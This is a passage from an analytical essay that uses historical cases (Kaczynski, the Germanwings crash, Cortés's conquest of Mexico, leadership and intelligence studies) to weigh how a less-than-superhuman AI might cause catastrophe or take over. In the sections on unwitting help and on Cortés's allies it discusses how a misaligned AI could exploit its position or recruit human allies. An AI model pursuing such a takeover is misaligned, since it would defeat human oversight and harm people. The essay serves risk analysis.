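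Clauset and Woodard also weakened one conclusion of the 2007 paper, which had rejected the log-normal distribution, another heavy-tailed shape. They found that the data could not distinguish it from a power law. The tail is heavy, but its exact form is uncertain. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published reply, objected to forecasting such events from past frequencies alone. It pointed out that a forecast made this way in 1864 would have given an expected number of zero US presidents killed in office over the next 40 years; three were assassinated.

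Clauset and colleagues offered a simple model of how the heavy tail might arise. They assumed that each period of planning doubles the number of people an attack would kill, but that only 38 percent of plots survive each period without the authorities stopping them or the plotters giving up. Attacks twice as deadly will then be 38 percent as common, which matches the observed pattern. In this model all the plotters are equally able, and the deadliest attack comes from the plot that happened to last longest. They contrast the 2001 plot, apparently under way since 1996, with the attempted London bombings of 21 July 2005. The London plotters hurriedly imitated attacks from two weeks earlier, and none of their main charges exploded.

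The model shows only that luck could produce the pattern. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) derives almost the same curve by assuming that terrorist cells merge and break up over time, so that an attack's severity depends on the size of the cell rather than the length of the planning. A mixture of many inept groups and a few very capable ones could also produce a similar curve. The 2007 paper found that a country's political and economic features hardly help to predict how many people an attack there will kill, but this is not evidence of pure chance, because those features do not include the attackers' skill.

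In a video that the US government released in December 2001, Bin Laden said he had expected only the floors at and above the point of impact to collapse, and that he had been the most optimistic of the planners. The attacks therefore killed many more people than the plotters had planned. When death tolls from attacks have a heavy tail, the size of the worst attack is weak evidence that the people behind it were unusually able. A long run of small attacks also does little to show that people of the same ability could not cause a much larger one.

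## Two people who acted alone: Theodore Kaczynski and Andreas Lubitz

Theodore Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, and Andreas Lubitz, a German airline pilot, had no followers and no organisation behind them, whereas Al Qaeda chose, trained and funded its hijackers. Kaczynski was a mathematician with an exceptionally high childhood IQ score and killed three people over 17 years. Lubitz was a competent co-pilot with no reputation for brilliance. His job put him at the controls of an airliner, which allowed him to kill himself and 149 others in about ten minutes on 24 March 2015.

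### Kaczynski's seventeen years

Kaczynski (1942–2023) wrote that at age ten he scored 167 on the Stanford-Binet, an intelligence test widely used for American children. EBSCO, a reference publisher, gives the score as 157. Both scores are well above Schacht's 143, the highest at Nuremberg, but the two tests worked differently. The Stanford-Binet of the early 1950s compared a child's mental age with their actual age, so 167 meant that a ten-year-old did about as well as a typical sixteen- or seventeen-year-old. On a normal curve, only about one person in 250,000 would score that high, but scores calculated from mental age reach such extremes more often than the curve predicts, so Kaczynski was probably less rare.

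Kaczynski went to Harvard at 16 and became the youngest assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*. He resigned after two years, and in 1971 he built a cabin in Montana without electricity or plumbing. He estimated that he lived there on less than $400 a year, according to *Forensic Evaluation* (Johnson, 1998), a psychiatric report for the trial court. His parents sent him a small allowance.

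Kaczynski mailed or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995. Most sources report that they injured 23 people, though the Ninth Circuit counted only nine in its appeal ruling, *United States v. Kaczynski* (2001). Persistence made him more dangerous, but very slowly. The bombs killed nobody for more than seven years. The first death came in December 1985, and the other two came in the last five months of the campaign.

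Working alone kept Kaczynski poor, which slowed him down. In a journal entry quoted by prosecutors, he complained that one failed attempt had cost nearly $300 in travel and other expenses, not including materials (*Kaczynski’s Cabin Was Lab for Bombs, Prosecutors Say*, Los Angeles Times). That was about three-quarters of what he lived on in a year.

Isolation also protected him, since he had no accomplices to inform on him. The FBI set up a task force in 1979, according to the National Archives' *Insight into the Unabomber Case from the Files of its Lead Prosecutor* (2023), but did not catch him until April 1996. He was caught because he wanted publicity. In 1995 he promised to stop the bombings if major newspapers published his 35,000-word manifesto against modern technology. His brother David recognised the style and told the FBI, and that tip solved the case, according to the Los Angeles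 Times' *Last-Minute ‘No-Strings’ Offer Ended Tortuous Process*. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and received four life sentences.

Johnson provisionally diagnosed Kaczynski with paranoid schizophrenia, a diagnosis he strongly resented. She also observed that he took other writers' opinions as fact and collected whatever supported his own views. If she was right, he reasoned poorly about the beliefs he killed for, despite his mathematical ability.

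### The Germanwings crash

Lubitz was 27 and flew for Germanwings, a subsidiary of Lufthansa. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), by the French air accident investigation agency (BEA), gives the fullest account of the crash.

Nobody has published an IQ score for Lubitz. Lufthansa's flight school accepted him in 2008, when it took 384 of 6,530 applicants, or about 6 percent. The school tested mental ability and logical reasoning, among other things, so he would probably have scored above average on an intelligence test. His instructors rated him "above standard", but the captain's instructors had given the captain the same rating, so it isn't evidence of rare talent.

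On the flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, the captain left the cockpit during the cruise. Lubitz started a descent within half a minute and kept the door locked while others tried to get in. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later. BEA concluded that he had planned the crash and meant to kill himself. Crashing the aircraft required only a small part of the skill his training had given him.

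Lubitz had severe depression in 2008 and 2009. He regained his medical certificate on the condition that a relapse would invalidate it. He fell ill again in December 2014 and saw several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them suspected psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. The system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses, so Lubitz needed very little ingenuity to keep his position. He probably feared losing his licence, and he said nothing. His doctors, who risked punishment under German law for breaking confidentiality, did not alert the authorities either. One doctor had signed him off work for a period that included the day of the crash, but his employer never received the sick note. The pilots who flew with him reported no concerns.

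### Unwitting help

Lubitz had no followers, but he relied on many people who did not know what they were helping him do. Engineers had designed and built the aircraft, and mechanics had checked it the day before. Instructors had taught him to fly in a course that cost about €150,000, of which he had to pay €60,000. Germanwings alone employed about 1,750 pilots and cabin crew. Including the manufacturer, the maintenance firms and the airports, the number is in the thousands, though nobody has counted. Lubitz did not have to persuade or threaten any of them, because their ordinary work gave him control of an airliner full of people.

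A measure meant to make flying safer also helped Lubitz. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, and Lubitz used one to lock out his captain. BEA found that the regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

Kaczynski had unwitting help too. Postal workers carried some of his bombs, and his parents' money helped support him. But he still had to make the weapons himself, while Lubitz's helpers had already assembled everything he needed. Unwitting help is therefore much more useful to someone whose position gives them control of what others have built. An AI agent with a job and access to a company's systems would get some help of this kind without recruiting anyone.

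Unwitting help usually lasts only while the person's behaviour looks normal. As the aircraft descended, controllers in Marseille called it eleven times and the French air defence service called three times, while people in the cabin pounded on the door. They failed to stop Lubitz because he needed only ten minutes. Unwitting help is best suited to quick, irreversible harm. It is much less useful for a takeover, because the helpers would have to keep working after they saw what they were helping.

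### How far the comparison holds

Neither man had followers, and Lubitz, who had the right position, killed about fifty times as many people as Kaczynski, who had an extraordinary IQ. This supports premise 2, but the ratio means little because the two cases were chosen for their contrast. Anders Behring Breivik, who also acted alone and held no special position, killed 77 people in Norway in a single day in 2011. Kaczynski also tried to bomb an airliner in 1979, according to EBSCO, and if he had succeeded, his death toll could have been much closer to Lubitz's.

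The two men also wanted different things. Kaczynski usually chose particular people as targets. An appeal judge in his case, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2001), listed computer scientists, geneticists, behavioural psychologists and public relations executives. Kaczynski wanted the public to read his ideas, and it did. He also wanted to avoid capture so that he could kill again, which took time and money. Lubitz did not plan to survive, so he needed no escape. Counting deaths therefore understates how well Kaczynski achieved his aims. But he did not choose to kill so few people. He wrote in his journal that he intended "to start killing people", according to Associated Press' *Kaczynski Wrote of Plans to Kill, U.S. Says* (1997), and many of his bombs killed nobody.

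A better comparison is between Lubitz as a co-pilot and Lubitz as a flight attendant, a job he did for Lufthansa from 2011 to 2013 while he was still training. He had much the same general intelligence in both jobs, but only one put him at the controls. The harm someone can do through a position depends on what it lets them control, not on its prestige. Kaczynski had held a respected position at Berkeley, but a mathematics professorship does not give anyone control over dangerous machines.

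Intelligence may still have mattered in both cases. A less intelligent Kaczynski might have been easier to catch. Lubitz needed enough ability to pass a selection process that rejected 94 percent of applicants and then complete years of training. Getting his job took much more ability than misusing it. An AI might not need that ability to get a position, since, as Sotala pointed out, its owner could simply give it one.

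The harm that one pilot can do is also limited. The BEA found twelve earlier cases since 1980 in which a crew member had deliberately crashed an aircraft, might have done so, or had endangered or disrupted a flight because of a mental disorder. Seven were fatal, killing 425 people in total. The worst, the loss of an EgyptAir flight in 1999, killed 217 people, about 0.002 percent of Sotala's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Investigators could not establish why the co-pilot had acted that way. Very few positions, such as command of a nuclear arsenal, would let one person cause enough harm to reach Sotala's threshold.

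### How regulators limited trust in pilots

Regulators could not take control of the aircraft away from pilots, so after the crash they looked for ways to monitor them. Aviation medicine uses a "1% rule", under which a pilot may have up to about a 1 percent chance of incapacitation per year. The rule assumes that the other pilot can take over, but BEA pointed out that this can fail when a pilot crashes the aircraft on purpose. It suggested a target at least a hundred times stricter for mental disorders that might lead to such an act, but doubted that medical checks could achieve it. Most of the specialists it consulted opposed extensive psychiatric testing of every pilot, because serious psychosis is rare and hard to predict, and a patient can hide it. European rules adopted in 2018 required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start work and to give them access to support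 programmes.

The best-known change was the two-person rule. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended in a bulletin (EASA, 2015) that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant usually comes in.

BEA thought the rule would make a pilot's suicide harder but not impossible. In 1982 and 1994, captains had crashed airliners while their co-pilots were in the cockpit. The rule also lets in another person who might be dangerous. An EASA task force knew of no incidents caused by cabin crew in the cockpit and recommended keeping the rule, but German unions for pilots and flight attendants suggested abolishing it.

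EASA's *Summary of survey results SIB 2015-04* (2016) presents responses to a survey on how well the recommendation was working. That July, EASA (2016) replaced the recommendation with a weaker one, under which airlines were to assess the risks and decide for themselves whether to have a second person in the cockpit. OPSGROUP (2016), an information service for flight crews, called the new guidance "kind of loose".

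The relaxation lasted almost ten years, until EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (May 2026) restored the two-person recommendation. It reported that countries which require a second person, including the United States, China and Japan, had not found that the practice created more risk than it removed. By then the agency was concerned mainly with pilots who fall ill while alone, as a Lufthansa co-pilot did in 2024. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and an airline can do without the second person if it shows that its other precautions are equally safe.

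## Hernán Cortés and his allies in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and no local allies. Two years later, he and tens of thousands of Indigenous warriors captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Unlike Lubitz's helpers, who did not know what they were helping him do, Cortés's allies knew they were fighting the Aztecs, but they did not expect Spain to end up ruling them too. Some writers on AI use his conquest as a precedent because a misaligned AI might also begin as an outsider with few allies.

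### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an article for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly. He gave three examples from the early sixteenth century. Cortés faced an empire of several million people with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although his enemies sometimes had more cannon.

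Kokotajlo thought that better technology only partly explained Cortés's success. The Spaniards' armour did not make them invulnerable, and they had little gunpowder. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He guessed that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of conquering strangers and their opponents did not. An AI with a similarly modest advantage might therefore take over without radically new weapons. He imagined a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers of the winning side.

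In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk that June, Kokotajlo criticised the assumption that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. A force of 500 that doubled with every success would pass 80,000 after eight successes, so it would never have to face all its enemies at its original size.

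He acknowledged that he was not a historian, that he had read only Wikipedia articles, and that three cases could not prove anything about AI. He later read three long histories and decided that he had been right, but one of them was William Prescott's account from the 1840s. Dyck writes in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024) that recent historians have largely abandoned Prescott's story of resourceful Europeans overcoming an empire. They study how Spaniards and Indigenous groups formed alliances, each for their own reasons.

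Kokotajlo's argument also assumes that the AI has some advantage over its opponents in technology, strategy or diplomacy. A subhuman AI might be worse than people at strategy and diplomacy, so it matters how much skill in each the conquest required.

### From the coast to the capital

Cortés sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission and risked arrest if he went back empty-handed. At first he needed two interpreters to speak to the Aztecs. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard, had learned a Mayan language during eight years in Yucatán. Malintzin, a young enslaved woman whom a defeated Maya town had given to the Spaniards, spoke Mayan and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Aguilar translated Cortés's Spanish into Mayan, and Malintzin translated the Mayan into Nahuatl. She soon learned Spanish. Nobody can now say how much of the diplomatic skill that Kokotajlo credits to Cortés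 was hers.

Cortés learned through his interpreters that many towns resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. The Totonacs, who lived near the coast, became his first allies. He disabled his ships so that his men could not leave, and marched inland in August 1519.

In early September Cortés reached Tlaxcala, an independent state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and its army fought him at first. He wrote that he burned more than ten villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses, before the Tlaxcalans made peace. Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, considers these attacks the decisive reason for the alliance, since Tlaxcala could not sustain a war against a second powerful enemy. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, puts more weight on the chance to overturn the regional order. Both motives probably played a part.

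The Tlaxcalans soon influenced the expedition's route. According to *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Cañizares-Esguerra's review of Matthew Restall's 2018 book of the same name, Restall argues that they chose the way to Tenochtitlan. It included a detour to Cholula, a city that had recently left an alliance with Tlaxcala and joined the Aztecs. The Spaniards and Tlaxcalans massacred many of the city's people. Cortés claimed that he was preventing an ambush, but Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish Cholula. If so, they were using Cortés for their own purposes within weeks of joining him.

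The emperor Moctezuma let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan in November. Townsend found no good evidence for the popular story that he thought they were gods, and traced it to accounts written decades later. She thinks he let them in because they won battles in open country, and heavy Aztec losses near the capital would have encouraged subject towns to rebel. Restall suggests instead that Moctezuma wanted to add the Spaniards to his collection of exotic animals and people.

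Kokotajlo repeats the traditional account, in which Cortés took Moctezuma hostage and ruled the city through him. Most of that account comes from Cortés, who had a legal reason to exaggerate. The Spanish king could annex a territory only if it submitted voluntarily or lost a just war, so Cortés needed to show that Moctezuma had submitted before his people resisted. Townsend argues that Cortés did not arrest Moctezuma until about April 1520, when the Spaniard's position had become desperate. If she is right, Cortés partly made up the story, which is one of the best-known examples of his cunning.

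### Expulsion and siege

That April a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's, led by Pánfilo de Narváez, landed on the coast to arrest him. Cortés hurried there, defeated Narváez and recruited his men. While he was away, the soldiers he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was soon under siege. Moctezuma died during the fighting, and Spanish and Aztec accounts disagree about who killed him. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled along a causeway. Townsend estimates that they lost 400 to 600 men, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans.

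The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could have killed them. Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against Cortés, and some Tlaxcalan leaders were in favour, but the majority kept their alliance with him. Tlaxcalans later said he had promised them a share of the spoils and freedom from tribute.

Cortés also received help by sea. Seven ships had arrived by mid-1520 and three more came early in 1521, bringing men, horses and weapons. On 28 April 1521 he counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers. Only about 250 Spaniards had entered Tenochtitlan with him in 1519, by Restall's count, so most of these 900 or so men had probably joined him later. Cortés relied heavily on private adventurers and on ships that could bring more of them, which qualifies Kokotajlo's claim that the conquests succeeded more or less without support from home. The Spanish state itself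 sent him little.

Kokotajlo estimates that 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies took part in the final assault, or roughly 90 to 220 for every Spaniard and about 99 percent of the army. The allies also supplied food and carried the timbers for the thirteen boats the Spaniards fought from on the lake around the city. Leading families in Texcoco, one of the three cities that had jointly ruled the empire, changed sides and joined Tlaxcala.

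The allies' support depended on who seemed likely to win. During the siege, the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, and many of the allies left. By the usual account, they came back when the victory that Aztec priests had predicted within eight days didn't happen. Townsend points out that Cortés reported their return immediately after the arrival of another ship with powder and crossbows. In either case, the snowball effect that Kokotajlo described could also reverse. The city surrendered on 13 August 1521.

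### What the allies wanted and what they lost

Carballo explains why the alliance looked reasonable to the people who joined it. A powerful city in central Mexico usually demanded tribute from the places it defeated but left their government, religion and economy alone. Spain was beginning to impose much more direct control, but the allies had little reason to expect that defeating the Aztecs would cost them their way of life. The Spaniards were also few in number. Some towns joined them because Cortés burned the homes of those that did not. Moctezuma had offered a year's relief from tribute to places that stayed loyal, which Townsend considers a weak inducement compared with an immediate attack by horsemen.

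The Tlaxcalans got part of what they wanted. Their old enemy never recovered its power, and Spain allowed them considerable self-government for the rest of the century as a recognised "Indian Republic". They later fought in Spanish wars from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. Dyck reports the historian Stefan Rinke's finding that some Nahuatl-speaking groups briefly lived better after the war.

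But the allies lost their independence. As Kokotajlo notes, Spain came to rule the whole region, in violation of its treaties with them. In Tlaxcala, as elsewhere, missionaries suppressed the old religion, and repeated epidemics killed most of the population over the following century. The allies had not shared Cortés's wider aims, but they agreed with him that Tenochtitlan should fall, and that was enough for them to cooperate. By the time their interests diverged, they could no longer remove the Spaniards.

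Cortés did not keep control either, because the Spanish crown took the government from him within a few years and appointed a viceroy in 1535. Mexico is therefore more a precedent for lasting takeover by an overseas power than for takeover by one man, although that power's agents had begun the conquest without its permission.

### How much smallpox explains

Many readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* states the strong version of this view, that smallpox left the Aztecs unable to defend themselves. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics Kokotajlo credits, pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had weapons no better than the Aztecs'. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and Europeans in Africa were the ones who fell ill.

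Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading more. He gave his reasons in comments on a copy of his article. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had formed his main alliance and fled the city. It killed his allies as well as his enemies, and the Aztecs who survived still fought hard in 1521. Disease also played no part in Albuquerque's success. Kokotajlo argued elsewhere that even an empire that had lost nine-tenths of its people would have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. Barnett replied that a society with such losses stops functioning, so its strength falls by much more than nine-tenths. Kokotajlo thought the losses by then were closer to half.

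The timing shows that Cortés could find allies without an epidemic, but not that he could have won without one. Smallpox spread through the capital while he was rebuilding his army, and it killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, after less than three months in power. Its effects were also less equal than Kokotajlo suggests in his reply. It killed Aztecs and allies, but most Spaniards had caught it as children and were immune, so each new outbreak weakened the allies relative to the Spaniards. Kokotajlo wondered whether disease had enabled the Spaniards to betray their allies after the victory. That seems likely, and it weakens the precedent for lasting control more than the one for gaining allies.

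### Successful and failed conquerors

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked only conquerors who succeeded. He replied that three such conquests from one small part of Europe in one generation could hardly be a coincidence. He also said there had not been many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean. He had predicted a third case before he searched for one and found Albuquerque.

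His answer makes pure luck less likely, but the three cases are not independent. The conquerors had similar ships and weapons, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. Searching for another success also could not show how often such expeditions failed. When a listener at his talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same. Dyck describes another failure, in which Pedro de Alvarado, a former captain of Cortés, led an expedition to the northern Inca lands in 1534, lost many people in the snow of the Andes, and found that a rival Spaniard had got there first.

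Cortés later led expeditions to Honduras and California, and Restall considers him incompetent in both, even though he had more experience than in 1519. This suggests that his success in Mexico owed a lot to circumstances there. The comparison is imperfect, because neither place had a rich empire to capture or an ally like Tlaxcala eager to fight it.

### How much ability the conquest took

Restall, quoted by HistoryNet, calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was very lucky and survived what was really a civil war among Indigenous peoples. In his view, other Spanish captains made many of the decisions, and neither they nor Cortés controlled the final campaign. Rinke credits Cortés with charisma and a talent for organisation, but considers him typical of the minor nobles who went to the Americas to get rich.

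Townsend disagrees with Restall about the Spaniards' importance. She agrees that they came close to destruction and could not have won alone, but she thinks some Spanish expedition was bound to defeat the Aztecs eventually because of its technology. Her examples include horses, steel, ships, and the printed books that told Europeans about the wider world. Cortés recorded only one Spanish death in several weeks of fighting after the retreat from Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate the value of steel armour, since many Spaniards exchanged it for the Aztecs' quilted cotton, but the value of horses and ships is harder to dismiss.

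Both accounts support premise 2, since neither attributes the conquest to exceptional intelligence. But they have different implications for a subhuman AI. If Townsend is right, Cortés succeeded with ordinary intelligence because his equipment was so much better than his enemies', and an AI would need a comparable advantage. If Restall is right, Cortés needed a much smaller advantage, but he also controlled much less of what happened.

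Kokotajlo's question about 500 local warriors does not show how much Cortés's experience mattered, because those warriors would have lacked not only his experience but also ships bringing reinforcements and a plausible claim to represent a distant king. They would also have belonged to one of the local powers, whose rivals might have hesitated to help them.

### Helpless without allies, but able to find them

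The conquest supports the reply that human allies are decisive. The Spaniards depended on other people for food from the day they entered Tenochtitlan. If Tlaxcala had turned them away in July 1520, the expedition would almost certainly have ended there. A misaligned AI that nobody was willing to help might also fail, however clever its plans.

But Cortés did not need these allies from the start, since he had none of them when he landed. He had to find people who already had an enemy and offer them a better chance of beating it. He did not have to win over everyone or inspire the devotion that Feng showed to Hong. He also did not have to understand Mexican politics very well at first, because the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans understood it and had their own reasons to guide him. Societies today are also divided, and a government losing a war or a company losing to a competitor might accept help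 from an AI for equally practical reasons.

The parallel is weaker in two ways. Cortés arrived with several hundred armed men, so he could frighten people and prove his worth in battle before he had any local support. An AI would have to offer something else, such as money, technical work or military advice, and people could try to switch it off while they considered the offer. The Tlaxcalans also knew nothing of Spain's record in the Caribbean, where colonists had already enslaved much of the population, whereas people today have had many warnings about AI. Those warnings might not be enough if a rival seemed the more urgent danger. In 1521 Cortés's allies outnumbered his men by about a hundred to one, so they could reasonably have thought they could deal with the Spaniards later.

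## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six cases, with Kaczynski and Lubitz on separate rows. Most entries are judgements, and Kaczynski is the only person listed with a published IQ score.

| Case | Intelligence | Position | Followers or allies | Persistence | Luck | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler | Untested; strong memory, exceptional speaker | Chancellor from 1933 | Millions | Nine years from failed coup to office | The Depression; survived 1923, 1939 and 1944 | Six million Jews murdered; tens of millions in the war |
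| Hong Xiuquan | Untested; failed four examinations | None in an existing state | About half a million by 1853 | Years of preaching before the war | Guangxi was already near breakdown | Usually put at 20 to 30 million |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Leader untested; several science graduates | None | About 10,000 in Japan, few of them weapons makers | Five years of failed and partly successful attacks | Slow police, then a rushed final attack | 29 |
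| 11 September hijackers | Untested; mixed school records | None | 19 men, backed by al Qaeda | About five years of planning | Missed warnings; the towers collapsed | Nearly 3,000 |
| Kaczynski | Childhood IQ of 167 by his own account | None of use to him | None | 17 years | An attempt on an airliner failed | 3 |
| Lubitz | Untested; passed a selective entry test | Airline co-pilot | None who knew | None needed | Little needed | 149, besides himself |
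| Cortés | Untested; historians disagree | Commander of an unauthorised expedition | 80,000 to 200,000 allies by the end | Came back after losing the city | Smallpox, reinforcements, Tlaxcala's loyalty | Uncounted; at least tens of thousands in the siege |

### The pattern and its exceptions

Nobody in the table was superhuman, so premise 1 holds. Intelligence as measured by tests also seems to have little to do with the number of deaths. The only person with a measured score probably scored higher than the others would have, and he killed the fewest people.

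The people who killed many took over something that already existed. Hitler took over a state. Hong gave a doctrine to people who already had grievances, and Cortés joined a regional conflict that predated his expedition. The hijackers and Lubitz used airliners as weapons. Aum and Kaczynski, who had to make their own weapons, killed the fewest people. Making something dangerous seems to take more ability than gaining control of it.

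But a pattern is easy to find after the fact in a table of seven rows, and this pattern has exceptions. Timothy McVeigh built a truck bomb with one main accomplice and killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, more than Lubitz did.

The other columns are less consistent. Aum's members outnumbered the hijackers by hundreds to one but killed about a hundredth as many people, so followers' abilities matter more than their number. Persistence was essential to Hitler's career, but Lubitz didn't need it because his act took only ten minutes. Luck seems to have helped in nearly every case, but that is weak evidence of its importance, because one can find a lucky break behind almost any success and few people look for the lucky breaks of those who failed.

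Joseph Stalin fits the pattern of taking over something that already existed at least as well as any of the six. In April 1922 the Soviet Communist Party made him its general secretary, and his office assigned officials to posts across the country. Local party secretaries who owed him their jobs helped decide who went to party congresses, and the congresses elected the Central Committee, which could dismiss him. Lenin, the party's leader, dictated a note in January 1923 urging colleagues to remove him, but they kept him on after Lenin died a year later. By the end of 1929 Stalin had defeated all his main rivals, including Leon Trotsky, a much better speaker who considered him a mediocrity. Trotsky was not a neutral judge, and the historian Stephen Kotkin credits Stalin with enormous diligence and political skill. Millions of people died in the famine of 1932–33, after Stalin forced peasants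 onto collective farms, and his police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938.

### The test scores of ordinary politicians

Everyone discussed so far is known for having done great harm, so it helps to look at leaders whom researchers chose for other reasons. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers everyone who ran for municipal or national office in Sweden from 1982 to 2010, more than 200,000 people, and matches the men among them to their results on the army's enlistment tests. About 90 percent of Swedish men in the cohorts studied took these tests, nearly all at 18 or 19, so a political career could not have affected the scores.

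The written test measured problem solving and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and the army scored it from 1 to 9. The table below gives IQ equivalents, calculated from the scores and their standard deviation of 1.9.

| Group | Mean score | Approximate IQ equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 5.1 | 100 |
| Candidates for local councils who lost | 5.6 | 104 |
| Elected councillors | 6.0 | 107 |
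| Mayors | 6.4 | 110 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 113 |

Scores rose with each step in rank, and an average member of parliament scored higher than about 80 percent of the population. Family background explains only part of the difference, because the gap between elected politicians and their siblings was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. Parties also tended to put higher-scoring candidates nearer the top of their lists.

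But in 2011 members of parliament averaged 6.4 on the intelligence test, below lawyers and judges at 6.8 and doctors at 7.4. Politicians did relatively better on a second score, for which army psychologists interviewed recruits and rated qualities such as perseverance, sociability and calm under stress. On that score, members of parliament averaged slightly higher than doctors and considerably higher than academic economists. The two scores are not fully independent, because the psychologists saw each recruit's test result before the interview and interviewed only those who had scored at least 5.

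The Nuremberg defendants' mean IQ of 128 was about 15 points above the mean for Swedish members of parliament, though most of the defendants had held higher offices. The Swedish scores also cover only men born between 1951 and 1980. These men entered politics in a peaceful democracy where parties choose the candidates, and seizing power in a civil war may take different abilities.

### How closely intelligence and leadership are related

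*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined the results of 151 samples from 96 sources and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.21. The estimate rose to 0.27 after correcting for range restriction, which weakens a correlation when a sample covers only part of the range of ability. A correlation of 0.27 means that about 7 percent of the variation in leadership goes with intelligence (0.27 squared). The correlation was higher in studies that used other people's impressions of intelligence than in those that used written tests, so part of it may come from leaders seeming clever.

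With a correlation of only 0.27, the most powerful people should rarely be the most intelligent, even if intelligence helps. If both qualities follow a normal curve, someone who is one in a million as a leader is about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean in leadership. Their expected intelligence is only 0.27 × 4.75, or about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 119. About one person in ten has a higher IQ than that.

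The Swedish figures allow a rough check. The country's 349 members of parliament are about one in 20,000 adults. If they were the best leaders in Sweden, the same calculation would give them an average IQ of 112 to 116, depending on which of the two correlations one uses. The measured average was 113. Some of this agreement must be chance, since the members are surely not the 349 best leaders in Sweden. Still, the fact that many powerful people are of unremarkable intelligence does not prove that intelligence didn't help them.

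More intelligence may also stop helping at some point. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that followers have trouble understanding a leader much cleverer than they are, while rivals can challenge a leader who is not clever enough. Let *z* be the leader's intelligence in standard deviations above the group's mean, and Φ(*z*) the share of the group below that level. In one version of the theory, the leader appeals to members up to one standard deviation less intelligent, a share of Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1), and can be challenged by everyone more intelligent, a share of 1 − Φ(*z*). The first share minus the second is largest at *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. In a group with a mean IQ of 106, the best IQ for a leader would be about 124.

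In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested the theory on middle managers, most of them at multinational companies. About eight colleagues rated each of 379 managers, and 171 of the managers took a twelve-minute intelligence test. Ratings for effective styles of leadership generally rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The difference between 120 and the predicted 124 was not statistically significant.

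The evidence for the decline is thin. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and if their scores followed a normal curve, only about 40 of the 171 were above 120 and about ten above 130. Antonakis et al. also measured how managers appeared to their colleagues, not what they achieved. They cite research on American presidents in which the brightest performed better in office but had won by the narrowest margins. If the peak is real, it limits how much intelligence helps someone who needs followers, but it doesn't apply to someone like Lubitz, who didn't need any.

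### Assassinations as a natural experiment

Correlations cannot show whether an individual leader makes any difference, since a capable leader may rise only where events are already heading in the same direction. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, tests this using 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, small accidents largely decide whether the leader dies. Hitler left thirteen minutes before Elser's bomb exploded. The countries whose leaders died should therefore resemble those whose leaders survived in most other respects, so later differences between the two groups can be attributed to whether the leader died.

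Jones and Olken found that a country ruled by an autocrat was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after a successful assassination than after a failed one. They found no comparable effect when the target led a democracy. Assassinations also tended to make small conflicts worse.

So it can matter a great deal who holds a position, at least in an autocracy. This is evidence against an extreme reading of premise 2, in which anyone else with Hitler's office and followers would have produced the same result. But the study does not identify which of a leader's qualities made the difference, and a leader's aims may matter more than ability. A failed attempt can also make a ruler more repressive, and if that happens often, part of the 13-point gap comes from the survivors' repression.

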